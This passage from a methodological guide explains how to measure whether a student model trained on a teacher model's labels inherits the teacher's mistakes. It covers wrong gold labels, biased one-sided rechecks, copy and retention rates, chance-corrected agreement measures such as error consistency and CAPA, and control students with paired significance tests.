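- The gold label is wrong on 30 items. The teacher is right on 92% of these, which gives about 28 items that only look like mistakes.

The teacher-wrong group has about 105 items. On 28 of them, the teacher is right and the gold label is wrong, so a student that gives the teacher's answer is also right. Even a perfect student would therefore appear to have copied about 26% of the teacher's mistakes. On two or three other items, both the teacher and the gold label are wrong. These count as teacher-right if the two wrong answers are the same.

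In general, if *a* is the teacher's true accuracy and *g* the share of wrong gold labels, the share of gold errors in the teacher-wrong group is about

*ag* / (*ag* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*)).

The problem grows as teachers improve. With 3% wrong gold labels and 1,000 items:

| Teacher's true accuracy | Real mistakes | Gold errors | Gold errors' share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 194 | 24 | 11% |
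| 92% | 78 | 28 | 26% |
| 97% | 29 | 29 | 50% |
| 99% | 10 | 30 | 75% |

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, and according to the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share was 28% among images that one common classifier, a ResNet-50, got wrong, and 61% among those that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers got wrong. The exact figures depend on which relabelling is used, since the two disagree about 14% of the images, but the older one gives an even higher share, 69%, for the images that every classifier got wrong.

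An evaluator who gets more teacher-wrong items by collecting ones that other models are known to fail risks adding mislabeled items. ImageNet-Hard is a test set of images that a strong model could not classify, and Guo found that 32% of the images it took from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that several test sets derived from ImageNet have error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as ImageNet's own.

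### Gold labels from the teacher's own source

The calculation above assumes that errors in the gold labels are independent of the teacher's errors. If the gold labels come from the teacher or a closely related model, they will often contain the same mistakes the teacher makes. An item with a shared mistake counts as teacher-right, and a student that repeats the mistake is marked correct.

Suppose an evaluator saves money by using a second run of the teacher in the earlier example as the gold standard. Both runs mislabel the same 50 messages, so these persistent errors, which a student is most likely to inherit, all move to the teacher-right group. If each borderline message has only one likely wrong answer, the two runs differ on about 54 of them. These make up the entire teacher-wrong group, and the gold label is wrong in half of them.

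Laya's test set has a similar problem, because Khan and Misri kept only the messages that their language model answered as intended. If an evaluator treated those answers as the teacher's, the teacher would count as correct on every test message by construction. The screening removes some bad labels, but it can't remove an error that the model makes both when writing a message and when reading it.

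To estimate how many errors remained in the gold labels, Khan and Misri gave all 1,065 test messages to a language model from another family. It disagreed with the gold label on 37 messages, or 3.5%. Laya, averaged over four training runs, was wrong on 39.9% of these messages and 12.2% of the others. Some of its apparent errors may therefore be errors in the gold labels. However, the 37 messages may also be harder or more ambiguous than the rest, and no person checked them. Any correction would be small, because only about 15 of Laya's 140 errors fell on the disputed messages. Accepting either the gold label or the second model's label would raise Laya's accuracy from 86.9% to 88.0%.

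Those figures imply that Laya gave the gold answer on about 22 of the disputed messages, the second model's answer on about 12 and some other answer on about 3. If the gold label is wrong on any of the 22, Laya repeated its labeller's mistake and was marked correct. The check also misses errors that both language models make, so 3.5% is not an upper limit on the share of wrong gold labels.

Shared errors can also distort a comparison between two students. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations of two medical tests scored against an imperfect reference. The estimated difference between the tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. The same bias could affect a comparison between a student trained on the teacher's labels and one trained on human labels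 if the teacher also supplied the gold labels.

It is better for people to label the test items, even when a model labels the training items. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for combining human-verified test labels with realistically noisy training labels. In their dataset for detecting statements that a source text does not support, people annotated each sample up to six times, and the training labels also come in four deliberately noisy versions. The teacher can still influence human labels, for instance if annotators see its suggested label and only have to accept or change it.

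Automatic tools for finding wrong labels can only partly replace people. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that inspects how each training example would change a trained model. On a collection of small photographs with human labelling errors, the tool found 54% of the errors that confused classes from different broad categories, but only 28% of those that confused classes within the same category. It tends to miss errors between similar classes, which a teacher is also likely to make.

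### Checking the gold labels blind

Re-checking only the 105 teacher-wrong items for gold errors biases the result. A correction can move an item from teacher-wrong to teacher-right, but no item can move the other way, so the teacher's measured accuracy can rise but not fall.

In medical testing this practice is called discrepant resolution, and the FDA advises against using it to revise results. In the FDA's worked example, a new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. Re-testing the other nine patients with a perfect method, and correcting the older test's results, raises the apparent agreement to 219, or 99.5%. Settling those nine by coin toss would also have raised it. But the new test was actually right on only 212 patients, or 96.4%. Both tests were wrong on seven of the patients where they agreed, and nobody re-tested those patients.

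The same thing can happen when researchers evaluate language models. *TalkTag* (2026) presents a model that marks grammatical errors in transcribed speech. After blind reviewers checked the 44 test utterances on which the model differed from the human reference, its score on utterances containing errors rose from 66.7% to 82.8%. The reviewers may well have been right each time, but because they checked only disagreements, the score could not have fallen. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), the agreement score for an automatic classifier was 0.950 after a one-sided check and fell to 0.900 after the researchers added a second blind annotator and a blind adjudicator.

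The number of errors a one-sided check misses depends on where the gold labels came from. In the example with 1,000 items and independent errors, the teacher and the gold label are both wrong on only two or three items, so the check misses little. If the teacher and the gold labels share a source, both could be wrong on dozens of items. The evaluator can estimate how many by re-checking some of the items where they agree, as the FDA and Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) recommend for medical tests.

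For the split, a blind re-check could work as follows:

1. Mix all the teacher-wrong items with a random sample of the teacher-right ones.
2. Hide the gold label, the teacher's answer and the group each item came from.
3. Have three reviewers label every item independently, with "cannot answer" as an option.
4. Adopt any label that at least two reviewers choose, and set aside items without such a majority.
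5. Divide the items again using the new labels.

If the sample contains 100 of the 895 teacher-right items, each shared error found in the sample represents about nine in the whole group. Finding none is only moderately reassuring, because up to 3% of the group, or 27 items, could still be shared errors.

The last steps follow the rule that Philippov and colleagues set before correcting their word-sense benchmark. Three professional lexicographers reviewed 363 of its 4,917 items without seeing the existing label or one another's choices. At least two agreed on a sense for 307 items, and for 211 of these the agreed sense differed from the existing label. The other 56 items were removed from the benchmark. The blinding was incomplete because the interface highlighted senses that earlier annotators or models had found plausible. The selection was also one-sided because the 363 items were chosen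 after a panel of models disputed their labels, so every correction moved a label towards an answer that some strong model preferred. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that this favours language models.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and testing them on items with known answers can show how many. On such items, the annotator who checked images for Guo missed 4 of 14 wrong labels but flagged no correct ones. Language models did much worse as reviewers on one set of photographs. The same annotator found wrong labels on about 14 of 140 images, and two models, whose objections counted only when both objected to the same label, caught one of them.

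### Ambiguous items

Some teacher-wrong items have no single right answer. If the company's instructions do not say where a complaint about a charge after cancellation belongs, "billing" is a reasonable choice. A student that repeats it has adopted the teacher's interpretation but has not clearly made an error. Such items are common where models and gold labels disagree. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) studied sexism detection in Arabic comments and found that annotators disagreed about 31% of the test comments. Three models, including a large language model, had error rates 19 to 21 percentage points higher on these than on comments with unanimous labels.

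Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way to estimate how much of a model's error comes from ambiguity. They used four educational tasks with ordered categories, such as grading the grammar of a sentence. Two people who had not helped to make the gold labels worked through a small sample with the same instructions as the model. If *h* is the people's error rate and *m* the model's, the method attributes

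*hm* / (*h* + *m*)

to the task and the rest to the model. It makes this calculation separately for errors of one category, which suggest an unclear boundary, and for larger errors, which suggest a misunderstanding of what the categories mean. Between GPT-3.5 and the much newer GPT-5, the part attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point on every task, while the part attributed to the model shrank.

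The formula produces much of this stability, which Xu and colleagues take as support for the method. If people err on 10% of items and a model improves from 40% errors to 20%, the part attributed to the task falls only from 8.0% to 6.7%, whatever the real causes of the errors. The split requires identifying the ambiguous items, but the method gives only a total for each task.

The blind re-check can identify them more directly. If all three reviewers reject the teacher's answer, it was probably a real mistake. If one of them independently chose it, the item may be ambiguous, and the evaluator can report such items separately. Three reviewers are few for this purpose, and even experts often disagree on disputed items. The lexicographers in the word-sense study all chose the same sense for only 124 of the 363 items. Clearer instructions or broader categories may resolve more cases than adding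 reviewers would.

### Fixing the split

The threshold for near-duplicates, the number of teacher runs, the treatment of abstentions and the rule for correcting gold labels all affect which items count as the teacher's mistakes. An evaluator who makes these choices after seeing the students' answers can shift the result without meaning to. For example, they may be inclined to recheck a gold label only when a favoured student's answer is marked wrong.

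Letting a model's answers determine which labels are rechecked creates the same difficulty. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a benchmark on inferring speakers' attributes from text, researchers oversampled items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the original labels, had people re-annotate them, and later tested Claude on them. They hid Claude's outputs from the primary annotators and tested other models too, but still advise caution in interpreting Claude's scores.

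The evaluator should therefore save the items in each group, with their gold labels and the teacher's answers, before scoring any student. Philippov and colleagues publish their corrected benchmark with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If someone later finds an error in the gold labels, the evaluator can issue a new version of the split and rescore every student on it.

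## What to measure on each part of the split

With the split fixed, the evaluator runs the student on the same items and compares each answer with both the gold label and the teacher's answer. Three rates describe the outcome:

- The *retention rate*, *r*, is the share of teacher-right items that the student also gets right.
- The *recovery rate*, *w*, is the share of teacher-wrong items that the student gets right.
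- The *copy rate*, *c*, is the share of teacher-wrong items on which the student gives the teacher's own wrong answer.

On a teacher-wrong item, the student can also make a different mistake than the teacher did, so *w* and *c* don't have to add up to 100%.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 test messages fall into four classes and the teacher gets 850 of them right. A student trained on the teacher's labels answers as follows:

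| Student's answer | Teacher-right items (850) | Teacher-wrong items (150) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 805 | 60 | 865 |
| The teacher's wrong answer | – | 66 | 66 |
| Another wrong answer | 45 | 24 | 69 |

The retention rate is 805/850, or 94.7%, the recovery rate is 60/150, or 40%, and the copy rate is 66/150, or 44%.

If *a* is the teacher's accuracy, teacher-right items make up a share *a* of the test set and teacher-wrong items the remaining 1 − *a*. So

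student accuracy = *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·*w*,

which is 0.805 + 0.060 = 86.5% here. The student beats the teacher when this exceeds *a*, or equivalently when

(1 − *a*)·*w* > *a*·(1 − *r*).

This is the earlier comparison of corrected errors (*F*) with lost right answers (*L*), expressed as rates. In the example, 60 corrections and 45 losses give a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

The more accurate the teacher, the fewer right answers the student can lose and still beat it. With a recovery rate of 40%, this student needs a retention rate above 92.9% to beat its teacher. If the teacher were right on 970 items, a student with the same recovery rate would correct only 12 mistakes and would need a retention rate above 98.8%.

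The copy rate doesn't appear in the formula for accuracy. The student's 90 errors on teacher-wrong items could all be copies, or none of them could be, and its accuracy would still be 86.5%. The copy rate does affect how often the two models agree:

agreement = *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·*c*.

In the example, the student and teacher agree on 805 + 66 = 871 items, or 87.1%. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones and often found agreement noticeably above the teacher's accuracy. They took this as a sign that the student imitated some of the teacher's errors. The formula supports that reading, because a student that copies no errors can't have an agreement rate above the teacher's accuracy, *a*. Agreement of 87.1% with a teacher that is 85% accurate therefore implies at least 21 copied errors. The true number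 is 66, because agreement is also lowered by the 45 items that the teacher got right and the student got wrong. For the same reason, agreement below the teacher's accuracy doesn't rule out copying.

Engineers use similar measures when they replace a deployed model with a newer one. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) calls the retention rate "backward trust compatibility". *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatiblility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion* (2023) uses "negative flips" for the share of all items where a right answer was lost, which is 4.5% in the example.

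Srivastava and colleagues also define "backward error compatibility", the share of the new model's errors that fall on items the old model also got wrong. For the student this is 90 of 135, or 67%, compared with about 15% if its errors were unrelated to the teacher's. This share is a poor measure of copying because it includes the 24 items on which the two models made different mistakes, and because it also depends on retention. If the student had lost only 10 right answers instead of 45, the share would be 90%, even with the same answers on the teacher-wrong items.

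### What holds by construction

The teacher scores 100% on the teacher-right items and 0% on the teacher-wrong ones because the evaluator sorted the items by whether the teacher answered them correctly. Any student whose answers differ from the teacher's will therefore tend to look worse than the teacher on the first group and better on the second, whatever it has learned.

A student that guesses at random among the four classes would get about 38 of the 150 teacher-wrong items right, a recovery rate of 25%. A second run of the teacher can have an even higher recovery rate. In the earlier example of repeated teacher runs, 30 of the 80 errors in one run were due to chance. A second run would get about 27 of those 30 right, so the teacher would appear to have corrected 34% of its errors. But the second run would also get about 27 messages wrong that the first run got right, so the teacher's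 accuracy would not change.

We should conclude that a student corrects its teacher's errors only if its corrections outnumber the teacher's right answers that it gets wrong, and its recovery rate exceeds that of a suitable comparison, such as a second run of the teacher or a control student.

The selection also affects the scores of models that had no part in it. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built hard test sets by training simple classifiers on one model's internal representations and removing the items that most of the classifiers got right. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Scores fell especially far when the tested model and the filtering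 model came from the same pretrained model, even though the researchers had trained the two separately. A student that shares a pretrained model with its teacher could likewise score especially low on the items its teacher got wrong.

In self-training, a student that begins as an exact copy of its teacher has a retention rate of 100%, a recovery rate of 0% and a copy rate of 100% before it trains on any pseudo-labels, so its copy rate cannot rise during training.

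Comparing changes in the two parts can also be misleading. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) measures how much distillation raises agreement with the teacher on each part, relative to control models. Agreement is the retention rate on teacher-right items and the copy rate on teacher-wrong ones. The paper uses the term "negative asymmetric transfer" when the copy rate rises by more than the retention rate. If the control models already retain 94% of the right answers, retention can rise by at most 6 points, while the copy rate usually has much more room to rise. The two parts also differ in size. In the example, a 10-point rise in the copy rate is 15 more copied errors, and a 2-point rise in retention is 17 more right answers. A student with both changes would show negative asymmetric transfer even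 though it gained more right answers than copied errors. Reporting the number of items next to each rate makes this visible.

### Matching wrong answers

With only two classes, an item the teacher gets wrong has one possible wrong answer, so every error the student makes on it matches the teacher's. The copy rate is then *c* = 1 − *w*, which gives no information beyond the recovery rate *w*. Burns and colleagues converted all 22 of their language datasets to two classes, so on those tasks these rates can't distinguish a student that learned the teacher's mistake from one that found the item hard for its own reasons.

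With more than two classes, you can also measure how often the student's wrong answers match the teacher's. In the four-class example, the student is wrong on 90 of the items the teacher got wrong, and it gives the teacher's answer on 66 of those 90, or 73%. A student choosing at random among the three wrong answers for each item would match the teacher on about 30.

However, random choice is a poor baseline when some classes are easy to confuse. A complaint about a charge after cancellation belongs under "cancellation", but anyone who mislabels it will probably call it "billing", and hardly anyone will call it a technical fault. Suppose every item has one tempting wrong answer, and each model, when wrong, chooses it 90% of the time and each of the other two wrong answers 5% of the time. Two models that err independently would then match on 0.9² + 2 × 0.05², or 81.5%, of the items that both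 get wrong. That is about 73 of 90, more than the 66 observed.

Language models choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choice. For 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. With random choice, about 23% of the models would pick the most popular wrong answer. On one question all 37 models picked the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did.

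If 60% were the right baseline for the example, 54 of the 90 answers would match without copying, leaving an excess of 12 instead of 36. But the 60% comes from other models and questions, so it is only a rough guide. Kim and colleagues found more matching among accurate models, so a baseline from weak models may be too low for a strong student. Some of their models may have trained on other models' outputs, which would make the baseline too high. Two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

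A baseline from the same questions is better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models and, for each pair, used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. A question with one very tempting wrong answer therefore gets a high baseline. For a student and its teacher, the equivalent baseline is how often other models that get a question wrong give the teacher's wrong answer.

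Tieman and Markou also distinguish between two models failing on the same items and giving the same wrong answers. They take the items that at least one model gets wrong and calculate the share that both get wrong, then the share of those on which the wrong answers match. In the example, at least one model is wrong on 195 items. Both are wrong on 90 of these (46%), and their answers match on 66 of the 90 (73%). The 46% can be high simply because both models find the same items hard. The 73% is a more direct measure of copying, provided that the baseline allows for tempting wrong answers.

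### Measures that correct for chance

Several measures summarise the overlap between two models' errors in one number. Most have the form

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would show. A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, defined *error consistency* in order to compare image classifiers with people. It counts two models as agreeing on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a* and *b*, the expected agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). In the example:

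- Both models are right on 805 items and both are wrong on 90, so the observed agreement is 89.5%.
- The expected agreement is 0.85 × 0.865 + 0.15 × 0.135, or about 75.6%.
- Error consistency is therefore (0.895 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756), or about 0.57.

The correction matters because two accurate models agree on most items whether or not their errors are related. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) says uncorrected overlap "mostly restates accuracy".

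Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give error consistency a more concrete meaning. They treat one model as copying the other's result, right or wrong, on a random share of the items and being right or wrong independently on the rest. If the two accuracies are equal, error consistency equals the share copied. If they differ, it needs an adjustment, which brings the example's 0.57 down to a copied share of about 55%. This "copying" only describes the overlap. Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers with different designs were more consistent with one another than people were, although none had learned from another's labels.

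Error consistency has three limitations for a study of inherited errors:

- It ignores which wrong answer each model gives, so it would be 0.57 even if none of the 90 wrong answers matched.
- It cannot be high if the accuracies differ much. Suppose a student is 97% accurate and all 30 of its errors are copied from the teacher. Its error consistency with the 85% accurate teacher is only 0.30, lower than for the student in the example.
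- It is useless within one part of the split. The teacher is always wrong on teacher-wrong items, and when one model is always wrong, error consistency is 0 whatever the other does.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that takes account of the chosen answers and the models' probabilities. They call it *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA. For each item, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same answer and adds up the products over all possible answers. The result is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all items is the observed agreement. With *K* classes, the expected agreement is

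*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*K* − 1),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer.

If only the chosen answers are available, each gets a probability of 1. The observed agreement in the example is then the familiar 87.1%, the expected agreement is 74.2%, and CAPA is 0.50. The table shows how the two measures would change if a different number of the 90 wrong answers matched:

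| Matching wrong answers, of 90 | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 66 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

CAPA distinguishes the three cases, but a positive value is not evidence of copied errors. CAPA also counts agreement on correct answers, and the two models are right on the same items more often than their accuracies predict, so it is positive even when the student copies nothing.

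The expected agreement in CAPA also assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the same weak baseline as before. Goel and colleagues chose it for multiple-choice questions, where the order of the options is arbitrary and "option B" has no fixed meaning. For tasks with fixed classes, they suggest using how often each model wrongly predicts each class. That would account for a class that is a common mistake overall, but not for one that is a common mistake only on a particular kind of message.

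CAPA uses probabilities, so it can distinguish a narrow preference for an answer from a strong one, but its score also depends on confidence. For example, two identical models that choose between two classes and are right on 85% of items have a CAPA of 0.22 if they always give their chosen answer a probability of 80%. If they always give it 99%, CAPA is 0.93, even though their choices and errors are the same. Training on pseudo-labels can make a student more confident, so a rise in CAPA during training does not necessarily mean that the student shares more of its teacher's errors.

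Both measures are useful for comparing many pairs of models, but the copy rate measures inheritance more directly. All of these figures need a margin of error. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing items at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, then recalculating the measure, and repeating this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Even with 400 items, they found intervals for error consistency about 0.2 wide. In the example, the 95% interval for the copy rate is wide, from about 36% to 52%, because the rate is based on only 150 items. The interval for retention is about 93% to 96%, and the interval for the student's gain in accuracy over its teacher is −0.5 to +3.5 points.

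### Confidence on copied errors

The copy rate counts a copied error the same whether the student gives "billing" a probability of 51% or 97%. But if the company sends a person every message on which the classifier is less than 90% confident, that person would see only the 51% error. The share of copied errors above that cutoff shows how many would go unreviewed.

To measure confidence, the evaluator can record the probability the student gives to the teacher's wrong answer and to the gold label on each teacher-wrong item. Averaging these over all 150 teacher-wrong items is better than averaging over only the 66 copied errors, where the student already prefers the teacher's answer, because the full set also captures smaller shifts. For example, training might raise the probability of the teacher's wrong answer from 20% to 45% on many items while the right answer stays ahead at 55%. Those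 items would not count as copied errors, even though the student had moved towards the teacher's mistakes.

Confidence is especially informative in self-training. The copy rate starts at 100%, so it can't rise further if training entrenches an error, but the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer can. Arazo and colleagues' account of confirmation bias predicts that it will.

However, training often makes a model more confident about everything, so the evaluator should also check the student's confidence in its right answers and its other errors. If confidence has risen equally in all three groups, the rise is weak evidence that the student inherited the teacher's mistakes. A rise only in the copied errors is stronger evidence, though those items may simply have the most tempting wrong answers.

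If a language model returns only text, without probabilities, an evaluator can ask it the same question several times and estimate the probability of the teacher's wrong answer from the share of runs that give it. Tieman and Markou collected five answers per question from each model and compared every answer from one model with every answer from the other, which gives up to 25 comparisons per question. Five answers can only estimate a probability in steps of 20 percentage points, so the average over many questions is more reliable than the estimate for any single question.

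## Control students and planted errors

In the worked example, the student gives the same wrong answer as the teacher on 66 of the 150 items the teacher got wrong. It would have made some of these errors even without the teacher's labels, because a message that misleads the teacher is probably hard to classify. To find out how many of the 66 errors came from the labels, the evaluator has to estimate how many the student would have made without them.

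### Why unrelated models make the same mistakes

Models that never learned from one another still fail on the same items, often in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. But a majority vote of 15 models got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because so many models got the same questions wrong.

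Similar training increases the overlap between models' errors. Kim and colleagues found that language models agree more often on wrong answers if they share a developer or base architecture, or are similar in size. Two Llama models, one of them a vision model built on a text-only relative of the other, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Students and teachers are often related in similar ways.

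Goel and colleagues tested whether errors become more alike as models improve. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy on two collections of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. Within each group, they averaged CAPA, their chance-corrected measure of agreement, over models from different developers, so that successive versions of one company's model could not inflate the result. CAPA rose with accuracy on both collections and within individual subject categories. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Since CAPA also counts agreement on right answers, matching mistakes may account for only part of the rise.

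CAPA was only slightly higher on harder questions, and Goel and colleagues conclude that difficulty doesn't explain why stronger models are more alike. Difficulty is still a problem for the copy rate, which is measured only on items the teacher got wrong.

An evaluator could estimate the expected overlap from other models' answers to the same questions, as Tieman and Markou do. That baseline accounts for wrong answers that are common across models, but not for what the student and teacher share from their own pretraining. A *control student* accounts for both because it starts from the same model as the student and trains on the same messages, with the same settings and number of steps, but without this teacher's errors in its labels.

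### The excess copy rate and its paired test

Suppose the evaluator trains a control student on gold labels and runs it on the same 150 teacher-wrong items. It gives the teacher's wrong answer on 45 of them, although it never saw one of the teacher's labels. The two students compare as follows:

| | Control copies the error | Control does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student copies the error | 33 | 33 | 66 |
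| Student does not | 12 | 72 | 84 |
| Total | 45 | 105 | 150 |

Inheritance is estimated by the *excess copy rate*, which is the student's copy rate minus the control's, here 44% − 30% = 14 percentage points. Without a control, an evaluator would have attributed more than three times as many errors to the teacher's labels.

Both students answered the same items, so the evaluator should compare them item by item. The 33 errors that both copied and the 72 that neither copied don't show which student copies more, so the test uses only the other 45. If the labels made no difference, the student alone and the control alone would be equally likely to have copied each of these. The exact McNemar test gives the probability that 45 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed 33 to 12, which is about 0.25% (*p* ≈ 0.0025).

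Let *b* be the number of errors that only the student copies, *c* the number that only the control copies, and *n* the number of teacher-wrong items. An approximate 95% interval for the excess copy rate is

(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*,

which gives 14 ± 8.5 points, or about 5.5 to 22.5. Treating the two copy rates as if they came from separate sets of messages would give a wider interval, from about 3 to 25 points, because it would ignore the fact that the same messages are hard for both students.

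The calculation assumes that the items are independent. If 40 of the 150 messages are near-paraphrases of one complaint, they are closer to one observation than to 40. In that case, the evaluator can bootstrap by resampling whole groups of similar messages instead of individual ones.

### Other controls

The gold-trained control is the most direct comparison, but it differs from the student in more than one way. Its labels contain no errors at all, for instance, whereas those of the student contain both the teacher's particular mistakes and a good deal of noise. Additional controls can separate these influences. In the example, they might give the following results:

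| Student model | Teacher's 150 errors copied |
|---|---|
| Trained on the teacher's labels | 66 |
| Before training | 54 |
| Trained on gold labels | 45 |
| Trained on gold labels with random errors added | 50 |
| Trained on another, equally accurate teacher's labels | 53 |

A pretrained student may already make many of the teacher's errors before it trains on the teacher's labels. Here it makes 54, and the evaluator can check which of them persist after training. If 42 of the 66 copied errors were there at the start, training removed 12 and added 24. This comparison doesn't show why the answers changed, since further training on any labels would also have changed some of them.

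Overlap before training also affects how much a student can gain. Goel and colleagues trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The more similar the two models were beforehand, the less the student improved (a correlation of −0.85). The correlation weakened to −0.35 once they accounted for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student.

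**Gold labels.** A control trained on gold labels has the same pretraining as the student and faces the same difficult messages, so neither factor can explain why the student repeats more of the teacher's errors than the control does. The obstacle is usually the cost of labeling. The company with the support messages could pay people to label 2,000 of its 10,000 training messages, then train one student on the teacher's labels for those 2,000 and another on the gold labels. Both students would be weaker than the classifier the company deploys and might copy errors at a different rate.

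**Random errors.** When random label errors make a student less accurate, some of its additional mistakes will match the teacher's because they fall on tempting wrong answers. To measure this effect, the evaluator can train a control student on gold labels after randomly changing as many of them as the teacher got wrong. In the table, this student makes 50 of the teacher's errors, 5 more than the control trained on clean labels. Noise in general could therefore account for about 5 of the original student's 21 excess errors.

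Uniformly random errors are a lenient comparison, since Khan and Misri found that errors towards a confusable option do more harm at the same error rate. A stricter control keeps the teacher's pattern of confusion between classes. If the teacher labelled 300 cancellation messages "billing", the evaluator relabels 300 randomly chosen cancellation messages "billing". A student that copies more of the teacher's errors than a control student trained on these labels has learned which messages the teacher gets wrong, not only which classes it mixes up.

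Soft labels need another control, because spreading probability over several classes can improve a student even if the probabilities carry no information. Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class and kept the rest of the training the same, including the true labels that the student also learns from. On photographs of house numbers, students with these uninformative targets reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with at most 95.4% for distilled students and 95.2% for students trained on the true labels alone. A gain in accuracy from distillation is therefore weak evidence that anything passed from teacher to student. Mason-Williams and colleagues claim knowledge transfer only if distilled students resemble the teacher more than both kinds of control do.

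The evaluator can also train a student on a different teacher that is equally accurate but makes different errors. Suppose teachers A and B are both wrong on 80 test items, and each is wrong on another 70 that the other gets right. The student of A makes 28 of A's 70 separate errors and 15 of B's. The student of B makes 13 of A's and 27 of B's. Each student makes more of its own teacher's errors than of the other's. A difference in ability between the students probably wouldn't explain this, because the weaker student would tend to make more of both teachers' errors.

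This comparison needs no gold labels for the training data, so the company could afford it. But it underestimates inheritance, because on the 80 items that both teachers get wrong, both students may have learned the error from their labels, and the comparison counts that as no difference.

Comparing a student with two teachers requires a control student even when the teachers perform about equally well. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, distilled two teachers into the same small student, which identifies web services from encrypted internet traffic. One teacher was a set of five networks that average their outputs, and the other was a single wider network. Their scores on validation data were within 0.2 points of each other. Abbasi compared the scores each model gives to show how familiar a connection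 looks, not the models' wrong labels. A student trained without any teacher already resembled the five-network teacher more, with a rank correlation of 0.749 against 0.707, probably because averaging makes that teacher's scores more typical. Without this control, readers would have attributed the closer match to distillation.

After Abbasi subtracted it, each distilled student had moved slightly towards its own teacher, by 0.007 for the five-network teacher and 0.026 for the wide one. The smaller shift was absent in one of the three training periods. Both shifts appeared only at a temperature of 4, which flattens the teacher's probabilities so that the less likely classes have more influence. Neither shift was detectable at a temperature of 1. At that setting, a teacher that is right 96% of the time gives almost all the probability to one class, so two such teachers produce nearly identical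 labels.

### Variation between training runs

Two students can differ even when they train on identical labels, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are set by a number called the seed. Khan and Misri's four clean runs of Laya were each 86.8% or 86.9% accurate, yet two runs disagreed, on average, on about 101 of the 1,065 test messages (9.5%).

The run with 10% random errors in its labels differed from a clean run on 8.1% of the messages, less than two clean runs differed from each other. It lost about 39 right answers and gained about 37, and the McNemar test gave *p* = 0.91. With 20% confusable errors, Laya changed 13.9% of its answers, losing about 107 right ones and gaining about 28. The seed alone is unlikely to explain such an uneven split.

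Students trained with different seeds probably disagree more often on items the teacher got wrong, because those items tend to be hard, and a small change in the model can change its answer on a hard item. If two controls in the example disagreed on 95 of the 1,000 messages, and the teacher was wrong on 50 of those 95, the controls would differ on a third of all the messages the teacher got wrong.

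The McNemar test can show that one trained student copies more errors than one trained control, but another pair of runs might give a different result. The evaluator should therefore train several students and several controls, in pairs that share a seed. Suppose five pairs have excess copy rates of 14, 9, 16, 6 and 12 points. The mean is 11.4 points, and the variation between pairs gives a 95% interval from about 6.5 to 16.3. This interval accounts for variation between training runs but not for the choice of test items. To include both, the evaluator can bootstrap items and seeds together, as Abbasi did.

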